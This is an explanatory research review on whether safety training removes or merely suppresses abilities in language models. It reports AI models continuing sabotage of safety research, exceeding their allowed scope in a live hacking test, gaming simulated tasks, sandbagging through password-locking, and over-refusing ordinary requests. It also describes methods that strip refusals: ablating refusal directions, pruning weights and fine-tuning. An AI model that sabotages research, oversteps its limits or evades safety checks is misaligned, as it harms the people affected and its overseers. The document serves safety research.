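The finding that the model "never starts" sabotage should also be read narrowly. In a separate UK AISI test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and its cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Overreach in a hacking exercise is different from sabotaging safety research, but these runs show that a clean record in one set of scenarios doesn't guarantee good behavior in another.

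### Histories the model did not write

Anthropic does not consider the 14% rate for Mythos 5 actively dangerous, because the histories were prefilled and "off-policy", meaning they contained text the model had not written. It also says that earlier models gave similar results in prefilled tests.

The objection is easier to assess with the two stages written out:

P(sabotage continues) = P(start) × P(continue | the model's own start)

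If the first factor is close to zero, so is the product, and Anthropic is right that a 14% continuation rate doesn't imply anything like 14% sabotage in use. The test also measures a slightly different second factor, the chance that a model continues sabotage another model started.

UK AISI's reply, which Anthropic prints in the same system card, is mostly about the first factor. A model could begin misconduct without seeming to, for example if it misunderstood the user's intent and the real intent became clear later, or if small violations grew into larger ones. An unusual context might also change how it behaves. If several models share a research environment, one could inherit a task that another had already sabotaged. The first factor is then the chance that *any* of them starts sabotage, which could be much higher than the chance for the best-behaved model. UK AISI also says that models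 that continue sabotage might be more likely to start it in untested settings, but that this relationship is unclear.

The second factor could be higher for a model's own histories than for off-policy ones, which the model did not produce. Anthropic has some evidence of this from a different experiment. It took internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, cut each session just before the destructive action, and had several models continue from there. Models were more likely to act destructively when the history was their own. Anthropic attributes this to selection, because the sessions were chosen for that particular model having gone wrong in them. But if a model started sabotaging research by itself, its history would be selected in the same way, so the off-policy histories may understate the danger in that rare case. The evidence is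 indirect, since the sessions were cut before any misconduct and so tested whether models would start misbehaving rather than continue.

### Whether the model can tell

Another problem with borrowed histories is that the model may recognize them. Prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from text that someone else inserted or edited. A model that stopped only because it could tell the sabotage wasn't its own would score well on a continuation test, but might still carry on with sabotage it had begun itself.

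Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a similar continuation test and then asked each model whether it had written the earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the misconduct histories. This high rate may not reflect good detection, because the experiment had no control. The researchers had no examples of serious misconduct that Opus 4.5 had really committed, so they couldn't check whether it would disown those too. On ordinary programming tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Some models were more likely to claim successful work, and hidden formatting tags left by the testing software also affected the answers.

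To get a cleaner measurement, Wang and colleagues turned to harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. Then they inserted text in the model's voice, which in some cases argued for the opposite choice, and recorded whether the model identified the text as foreign when asked and whether it went back to its usual preference.

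Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the inserted texts that opposed its preference as not its own, depending on their position, and never disowned its own text. Returning to its usual preference was largely separate from identifying the text. When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, the closest match to a continuation test, Opus 4.5 reverted without identifying the text in 28% of cases and identified the text but followed it anyway in 4%. Differences in style mainly affected whether the model identified the text, while conflict with its preference mainly affected whether it reverted.

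This gives some support to the idea of a lasting disposition, because a model can evidently return to its normal behavior without recognizing that anyone has tampered with its history. The result comes from video games, and how far it applies to sabotage is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues measured prefill awareness in their own test and found it low in all four models, so it is a less likely explanation for the April results. The contrast with the 88% for Opus 4.5 may come from differences in the models and histories, or in how the question was asked, since Wang and colleagues found that detection depended heavily on its wording.

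In a larger set of edited conversations, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turn when Wang and colleagues only asked them to continue, although several could identify it well above chance when questioned. Reading the transcripts for signs of suspicion therefore would not settle whether a model noticed the edit.

### Awareness of being tested

A model may also recognize the whole situation as a test, regardless of who wrote the history. In the April study, the preview of Opus 4.7 had the best continuation score, 0%, but it also raised the possibility of a test unusually often without being asked. Suspicion might partly explain its score. The released version continued in about 1% of cases in the more realistic environment, which would fit that explanation, but such a small change could have other causes.

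The models voiced suspicion of a test less often in the new environment. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in 1.3% of its continuation runs, and Opus 5 in 2.8%. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one. UK AISI also showed the models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and the other from a simulated version of the same kind of task, and asked which was the evaluation. In July, Mythos 5 picked correctly 88% of the time and Opus 5 95%. Opus 5, which had the lowest continuation rate, was therefore also the best at telling tests from real use. UK AISI says it cannot be confident that good performance in the test represents behavior in deployment.

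Other evidence indicates that awareness of being tested can affect what a model does. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases in which the model treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2 met this standard. These figures come from Anthropic's behavioral audit, not the sabotage tests. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect on behavior is, or even of its direction.

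Suspecting a test could make a model behave better, as one would expect, or worse, because nothing seems to be at stake. The testing company Andon Labs saw worse behavior in a simulated vending business, where Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. Some of Mythos 5's continuations could have a similar cause. The 14% might then be too high as an estimate for real work, just as Opus 5's 0.1% might be too low.

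### Willingness and skill

Both of UK AISI's tests measure propensity to sabotage, so a clumsy continuation that any reviewer would notice counts as much as a subtle one. The supplied history may also already contain the difficult part, which is the choice of a target and a method.

Anthropic separately measures models' skill at covert tasks, using tests such as SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on this test and a similar one, and roughly caught up only after extra prompting or training designed to bring out its best performance. So although Mythos 5 was much more willing to continue sabotage, it was, if anything, slightly less able to hide it. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at such tasks, but that alone doesn't show how often it would attempt one.

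It is hard to imagine removing the ability behind this kind of misconduct. A model that can prepare good training data knows most of what it needs to prepare bad data, so a developer who removed that knowledge would lose the research assistant too. Training can realistically change only the model's disposition. Opus 5's results suggest that training can make a disposition against sabotage hold well beyond the first step, at least in scenarios that the model can usually recognize as tests.

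## Where do refusal and harmful answering sit inside the model?

In prefill and continuation tests, researchers change the text a model reads and infer from its output what training has left in place. They can also alter chosen activations or weights inside the network and see which behaviors disappear. Two findings of this kind from 2024 supported the idea that safety training blocks harmful behavior and leaves the ability intact. Results from a larger experiment in 2026 are mostly consistent with those findings about refusal, but suggest that training also reorganizes how a network produces harmful answers.

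### Toxic features that survived training

For each token, a network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its own contribution to it. Part of each layer consists of neurons. A neuron has a key vector k, which determines how strongly a given residual stream x activates it, and a value vector v, which it adds to the stream in proportion:

contribution of one neuron = σ(k · x) v

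Here σ is a fixed function that stays close to zero when the stream does not match the key.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model from OpenAI, for neurons whose value vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 24,576 pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

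Small changes across many layers had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less, while the toxic value vectors had barely changed. When Lee and colleagues enlarged the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458 without any retraining.

Later work corrected part of this explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) gave the toxic neurons in four pretrained models the activations they would have after DPO, and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, about half of which pushed slightly more toward toxicity than before. The weights still barely changed, so the correction applies to how DPO bypasses the toxic features, not to whether they survive.

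Toxicity is a limited stand-in for dangerous ability, though, because swearing requires no special knowledge. The trained GPT-2 also continued its prompts in milder words rather than refusing them.

### One refusal direction, or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied refusal itself in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the end of each request and subtracted one average from another:

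r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. When the researchers removed each activation's component along r, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests. When they added r to the activations, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

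Even in 2024, refusal did not depend on this direction alone. On a separate benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the direction erased gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), but only 22.6% of the time with it.

In newer models, a single direction sometimes accounts for very little of the refusal. Winninger (2026) repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered after the erasure. The last two columns use Winninger's own method for finding directions.

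| Model | Single direction, 2024 method | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 80% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 51% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Erasing random directions had no effect on the two largest models, so the chosen directions matter, but even five of them explain little of the refusal in the 14B model. Factors other than size probably contribute, because Arditi and colleagues had success with one direction in a 72-billion-parameter model from an earlier Qwen generation. Unlike that model, the Qwen 3 models reason at length before answering. Winninger also warns that the scores depend on the AI judge, whose verdicts can change with its instructions.

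In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (identical directions score 1). Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories.

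These revisions complicate the account of refusal, but they don't weaken the case that a model that refuses still has the ability to answer. Erasing a direction supplies none of the answer, unlike a long prefill, so the model must already have had the ability to explain anything it can explain afterwards.

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

The refusal experiments show little about how a model composes a harmful answer once nothing stops it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for harmful answers. Their main tests used chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 and 32 billion).

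They started with harmful answers to 412 AdvBench requests, which they obtained from a version of each model that no longer refused. They defined the loss L as −log p(answer | request), so that a high loss means the model finds the answer unlikely. Each weight W then gets an importance score, averaged over the examples:

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −W × ∂L/∂W, which is −I(W). For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Weights with strongly negative scores help to produce harmful answers, while weights with positive scores make them less likely.

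Many of the helpful weights also do ordinary work. To protect that work, Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, and took a set difference:

weights to prune = (top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for harmless tasks)

Pruning a weight means setting it to zero. The researchers chose p and q using separate requests, aiming to reduce harmful answers as much as possible with little loss of general ability. They pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

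For Llama, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. If those percentages are comparable with the share finally pruned, most of Llama's candidates were also important for harmless tasks and so were not pruned. Orgad and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. The pruned weights are necessary for much of the model's harmful answering but could not produce it alone.

The effect depended on which weights were pruned. Pruning random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. Pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness, but less than pruning the top-ranked ones.

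### When refusal cannot operate

Pruned models refuse more often, so a fall in harmful answers could just mean that pruning had strengthened refusal. To rule this out, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal by pruning a different set of weights, and also started the model's answer with compliant text. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT's classifier, which gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and 1 to a fully compliant and specific one.

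Under these conditions, pruning the harmful-answer weights cut Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35 on HEx-PHI requests, which were not used to choose the weights. The pruned 14B Qwen model scored 0.13 and the 32B model 0.46. Many outputs broke down into repetition or nonsense.

The reductions were larger on AdvBench requests, the same kind of data the researchers used to find the weights. On these requests, they could cut harmfulness by 82% to 95% while losing at most 5 percentage points on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The HEx-PHI scores are a better guide to how far the effect extends, and the largest model's score of 0.46 means it could still give a good deal of harmful help.

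The effect also varied across other attacks. When translated requests came with instructions to play a role, pruning reduced harmfulness by more than 99% in all three models. In another attack, the real request followed 256 invented exchanges in which the model had complied with harmful requests. Pruning reduced harmfulness by more than 90% in the two Qwen models, but by only 44% in Llama. With 16 exchanges, the pruned Llama was slightly more harmful than the original.

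Orgad and colleagues used one category of harmful requests, such as malware, to find the relevant weights, then pruned them and tested the model on another category, excluding requests that belonged to both. Pruning for malware also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and this transfer may be the most informative result. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with one another, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

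The shared weights seem to play a general role in complying with requests that the model has learned to treat as harmful. They probably don't store dangerous facts, since a model doesn't need to know about malware to write hate speech.

### Refusal and harmful answering come apart

Orgad and colleagues found that they could remove either refusal or harmful answering and leave the other intact, a pattern neurologists call a double dissociation. After they pruned the harmful-answer weights, the 14B Qwen model still refused every harmful request, and it gave almost no harmful answers even when they supplied the opening of its answer. When they pruned the refusal weights instead, its refusal rate fell from 100% to 4%, and its harmfulness score reached 0.78. The two sets of weights overlapped very little.

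The researchers also looked for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning would match the effect of pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of the total. For harmful answering, Llama needed half its layers, and in the Qwen models no run of up to half the layers was enough. Refusal therefore acts like a gate in a fairly narrow part of the network, while harmful answering is spread much more widely.

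Pruned models also kept much of their understanding of harm, although ordinary questions would not have revealed it. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, the pruned 14B Qwen model refused 99% of the time, compared with 1% before pruning. When it was given the first words of an explanation, its answers scored 3.9 out of 5 for quality, down from 5.0. Llama's score fell from 4.6 to 4.2.

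Recognizing harm suffered more in Llama. Before pruning, it wrongly labeled 2% of benign requests as harmful, and afterwards 32%.

The same caution affected ordinary use. Instruction following fell more than any other general skill the researchers measured. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B model apologized first 73% of the time. Orgad and colleagues suggest that financial advice is vulnerable because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. General knowledge held up better. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14B Qwen.

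Pruning the weights linked to harmful answers does not make a model well behaved in general. Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, such as risky investments, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Pruning weights chosen for that problem reduced it substantially, while pruning the harmful-answer weights helped only occasionally and much less. An intervention that stops a model from answering dangerous questions might therefore do little about the sabotage that UK AISI studied, although nobody in this work tested that directly.

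### What fine-tuning restores

To test whether the pruned models still had the dangerous knowledge, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30 harmful requests with answers. This restored much of the harmful answering on new requests, as measured by StrongREJECT. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model about five categories of harm, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning.

Recovery was incomplete, and the StrongREJECT scores probably overstate it. Some answers had the form of a harmful response but little useful content. Asked to develop a tool for writing fake business reviews, the fine-tuned but unpruned Llama listed detailed features, and its answer scored 0.95. The pruned and fine-tuned version only named the tool and described it in one sentence, but its answer still scored 0.81. A second AI judge, which rated how much each answer would help a malicious user, gave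 the unpruned models a median of 9 out of 10 and the pruned ones lower scores overall.

The pruned models therefore look more like Model C from the first section, which kept its knowledge, than like Model B, which lost it. The remaining gap after fine-tuning might be a loss of ability, or it might close with more than 30 examples. Without a comparison model that never had the ability, the experiment can't show how close pruning came to removing the ability.

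Pruning gave some protection against accidental recovery of harmful answering. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions can weaken refusal, and it raised the unpruned Llama's harmfulness score to 0.300, while the pruned version reached only 0.036 after the same training. The benefit was much smaller for the 32B Qwen, which scored 0.224 unpruned and 0.153 pruned.

Orgad and colleagues then tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions in place of the harmful requests, but failed in all three models. As factual accuracy fell, harmful answering fell roughly in proportion, which suggests that the pruning damaged something both depended on. The contrast with the earlier pruning supports the view that they had isolated a way of using knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

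However, the facts about one dangerous topic might be easier to isolate than the facts behind trivia questions, which cover almost every subject. A later section examines unlearning methods, which try to do this.

### What alignment training changes besides refusal

Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answering was easier to separate from ordinary skills after safety training than before it. In a prefill test, they could reduce harmfulness in the aligned Llama by 92.2% while losing at most 5 points on TriviaQA. With the same limit on lost accuracy, they could reduce it by only 47.5% in the pretrained version. If safety training only added a gate, the separation should have been equally hard in both models.

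To see when the change happens, the researchers used OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training. The table shows how much pruning could reduce harmfulness after a prefill without lowering the TriviaQA score by more than 10 points.

| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Refusal working | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
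| After long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked largely by making the model refuse more, and most of the benefit disappeared when the model could not refuse. From the DPO stage on, pruning damaged harmful answering itself. A 10-point budget is generous for models that initially scored only about 43% to 45%, but the jump at DPO remains with a 5-point budget. The last three figures in the right-hand column then become 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%.

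The cause of this pattern is less certain, because the DPO version had received both more training and a different kind of training than the version before it. General training in following instructions does not seem to be enough, since a Mistral model with that training but no explicit safety training showed little separation once the researchers disabled refusal. Size also matters, as the effect was absent in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and strongest in the 14B and 32B versions. The pretrained Qwen models already showed strong separation, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to refusals in the models' pretraining data.

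Easier separation does not by itself make the model safer. With refusal disabled, the unpruned OLMo scored 0.60 for harmfulness after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 after DPO. Preference training made harmful answering easier for a researcher to damage, but the model could still give harmful answers just as well.

The models' ordinary behavior did not follow the internal change either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026) measured unsafe answers across the OLMo 3 stages. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then increased it, and the rate in the final chat model was 3.9%. A developer who judged the stages by these rates would have preferred the supervised fine-tuned model, in which harmful answering was still entangled with everything else.

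The refusal direction becomes more important over the same stages. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found no effective direction in an OLMo base model but did find one after supervised fine-tuning. Erasing it reduced refusal much more in the versions after DPO than in the supervised fine-tuned version. The direction's orientation stayed nearly the same, so later training seems to have made the model rely more on a signal it already had. As with the pruning results, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one stage.

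The simple gate account describes refusal well, since researchers can disable refusal and find the ability to give harmful answers still there. But the account needs revising, because alignment training also appears to concentrate the parts of the network critical for harmful answering into a smaller, more separable set. This change appears to extend beyond the first few words of an answer, where most of the difference in output occurs.

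### Whether the method of safety training matters

If training shapes these structures, a different method might produce a more robust gate. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, which, like DPO, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

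In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, training with reasoning also made the refusal signal build up gradually through the layers, while the other methods made it peak in the middle layers.

The behavioral results also varied. The table shows how often each version of Gemma gave harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests, most of which were disguised or reworded, and how often it refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

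| Training of Gemma 2 9B | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| With written reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% |

ORPO also gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in the other two models. Reasoning did not avoid excessive refusal in those models, with rates of 42.8% in Llama and 24.0% in Qwen. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method had all three of these properties: refusal spread across many components, safety that developers could strengthen without harming general ability, and errors that small edits could correct.

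They describe the training data as matched, but ORPO needs pairs of answers and used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so some of its advantage may come from the data. They also did not test whether harmful answering had become more separable. Their results suggest that the training method changes the gate, but do not show what it does to the ability to answer harmfully.

Training on more varied refusals may also help. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* reports that more diverse refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that erase a single direction. This fits the earlier finding that Llama and Gemma opened nearly all their refusals with the same few words, since a model that has learned one stock response may need only one internal signal to produce it.

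### Whether earlier safety training goes deeper

Developers can also begin safety training during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in models with 1.7 billion parameters, each pretrained on 600 billion tokens. The interventions included rewriting harmful passages to explain their risks and adding examples of refusals. The interventions began at the start of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it, and until then the model saw only safe material.

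Starting the interventions earlier in pretraining did not always make models safer. With ordinary sampling, models were usually safest when the interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through, whether tested right after pretraining or after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. Early interventions did not obviously reduce general ability.

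Starting earlier also made it easier for a linear probe to distinguish safe from harmful text in the model's final layer. Orgad and colleagues measured a different kind of separation, namely whether the weights that produce harmful answers are also used for other tasks. Better recognition of harm could strengthen refusal without making the ability to produce harmful answers any easier to remove.

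Even the last part of pretraining can affect how safety training turns out. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave models different data in the final stretch of pretraining, then put them through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. DPO eroded refusal more in some models than in others. The experiment did not identify a mechanism, but it means two developers could apply the same safety training and end up with models whose refusal differs in strength.

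## How much further training brings a refused behavior back?

Orgad and colleagues pruned a model to suppress harmful answers, then needed only 30 training examples to restore much of that harmful behavior. Further training is a stronger test than prompting because it can change the weights until ordinary wording works, whereas a tester who sends a thousand requests may still miss the wording that would have worked. But the result is harder to interpret. A short request supplies almost none of the answer, while enough training examples could teach chemistry to a model that had never seen any.

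### Telling recovery from teaching

One check is to use too few examples to teach the subject, as Orgad and colleagues did.

A stricter check is to train the model on examples unrelated to the tested content. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that if a model has lost the information behind a capability, training on data that contain none of that information should not bring the capability back, so if the capability does return, the model still had the information.

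The most informative check is a control: give the same training to a model that never had the ability. Let S_treated(n) be the treated model's score after n examples, and S_new(n) the score of the comparison model. The difference

R(n) = S_treated(n) − S_new(n)

estimates how much of the score came from what was left in the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that the treated model reaches 60% after 100 examples. If the comparison model reaches 30%, the other 30 points came from leftover ability. If it also reaches 60%, the treated model was no easier to train than one that had never learned the subject, which is what removal requires. Such a comparison model is expensive to train, and cheaper substitutes tend to differ in size or general skill as well.

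### Ten examples against refusal training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two models that their developers had trained at length to refuse harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through a paid service. The training sets held 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with answers, and none of these requests were among the 330 used for testing. The table shows how often GPT-4 then gave the models' answers the worst of five harmfulness ratings.

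| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the refusals.

Harmless training also weakened refusal, though less. After one pass through widely used sets of ordinary instructions, the two models gave the most harmful kind of answer to between 12% and 32% of the test requests, up from between 0% and 5.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with learning to refuse. Either way, a customer who only wants a better tutor or sales assistant can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. A company that controls the fine-tuning can limit this effect by mixing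 in examples of safe behavior. Adding 100 such examples to the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%.

This counts as recovery by the first two checks, because ten examples are very few and the sets of ordinary instructions were not meant to teach anything harmful. Without the third check, we can't tell exactly how much of the ability the models already had, but the ten examples probably taught little of it. The measurement is a bigger weakness because, as in the prefill tests, GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were, not whether they would work.

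### Willingness can return without full quality

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured the two separately. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), they estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" as a product:

E = C × A

C is the share of dangerous open-ended requests that the model complies with. A is its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Models rarely refuse WMDP questions because the questions are harmless. In case a model does refuse, the researchers ignore what it writes and score whichever of the four answer letters it gives the highest probability, so the test still measures what it knows.

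This is close to the two-factor formula for a harmful answer, with C replacing the compliant opening and A replacing the usable rest. A model that complies with 4% of requests and is able to answer 80% of them correctly would score 0.032. If fine-tuning raised its compliance to 95% without changing what it is able to answer, it would score 0.76.

Most of the original models in Meta's Llama 3 family complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. After researchers removed the safeguards, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by erasing the refusal direction, compliance reached as much as 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions barely changed, and ranged from about 55% in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% in the largest (405 billion). So refusals blocked access to more biology knowledge in the larger models. A test of the released versions would have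 missed this because their E was roughly flat across sizes.

Multiple-choice accuracy also didn't reflect a decline in the models' written answers. On 100 harmless trivia questions that required written answers, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Erasing the refusal direction caused hardly any loss, so the decline seems to be damage from the fine-tuning rather than a sign that the original model lacked the ability. A tester who relied on fine-tuning alone could easily mistake this damage for a missing ability.

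Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may be too high for a model that is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones, because its accuracy figure comes from harmless questions. It is still more informative than a compliance rate alone. A developer who reports that fine-tuning "restored" a behavior should say how much of the willingness came back and how good the answers were.

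### Models with a known hidden ability

Judging whether fine-tuning has recovered everything requires knowing how much there was to recover. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, arranged this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained each model on two kinds of example:

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(x with password, strong answer)}

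Here x is a task, the weak answers come from a much smaller model, and the strong answers come from a capable one. The finished model performs well when the password is present. Without it, the model still attempts the task rather than refusing, but does poorly, much like a model deliberately underperforming in a safety test. The researchers used the score with the password as the ceiling, then tried to reach it by fine-tuning the model without the password.

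On tasks that needed long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorize. Training on one group of problems usually unlocked the others, even when the groups had different passwords.

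The experiment also includes a rough version of the missing control. To produce the weak answers for programming, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, to imitate the strong model on a tenth of the problems, or about 380. It stayed far weaker. The locked 7-billion-parameter model needed about one demonstration to recover. The difference in size makes the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that the demonstrations brought back an ability the locked model already had.

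When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than its teacher, and it is very unlikely to have learned the extra ability from the demonstrations. But it stayed below its full ability however many mediocre demonstrations it saw, so the recovered score was an underestimate. This matters for the most advanced models, because nobody may be able to write demonstrations as good as the model's best work. Greenblatt and colleagues criticize a 2024 evaluation for this reason, in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

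A tester who lacks good demonstrations but can tell right answers from wrong ones can use reinforcement learning instead. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability but needed far more attempts. One version ran for 50 rounds, with 640 answers generated and graded in each. In mathematics, it did badly when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solved so few problems that there were almost no correct answers to reward.

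These failures are useful because the ability was certainly there. In another such case, fine-tuning on a subject that the researchers had not locked was not very effective at unlocking the subjects they had locked. An ability that returns after unrelated training must therefore have survived, but it may also have survived if that training doesn't bring it back.

How far these results apply to real models is debatable. A password is a simple switch added late in training. In a small experiment with toy models, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the model had been locked from the start of training, though the amount was still small. Researchers had also specially trained the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to bring back than an ability a model picked up by chance.

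### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the same idea before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone would be able to retrain the model, so its refusal rate at release was a poor measure of what people could eventually do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) simulates a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, enough to retrain the larger version of gpt-oss extensively but not to build an equivalent from scratch.

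The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained one version on biology, with expert data and a web browser, and another on 264 competition-style hacking challenges.

The retrained biology model improved a great deal on several tests. The released model scored 0 on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused them all, while the retrained model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The retrained model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though its training specifically targeted that skill.

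The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and without hints, every version scored 0% in simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and from browsing, whereas in the hacking tests the original model had never refused and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

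Training produced large gains in the subject where refusal had been holding the model back. In the other subject, a well-funded attempt to teach new skill produced almost none, partly because the model's main problems were general ones, such as managing time and using tools. The two subjects differ in other ways, and some of the biology gain was new ability. But the pattern is what one would expect if cheap fine-tuning mostly unblocks abilities the model already has.

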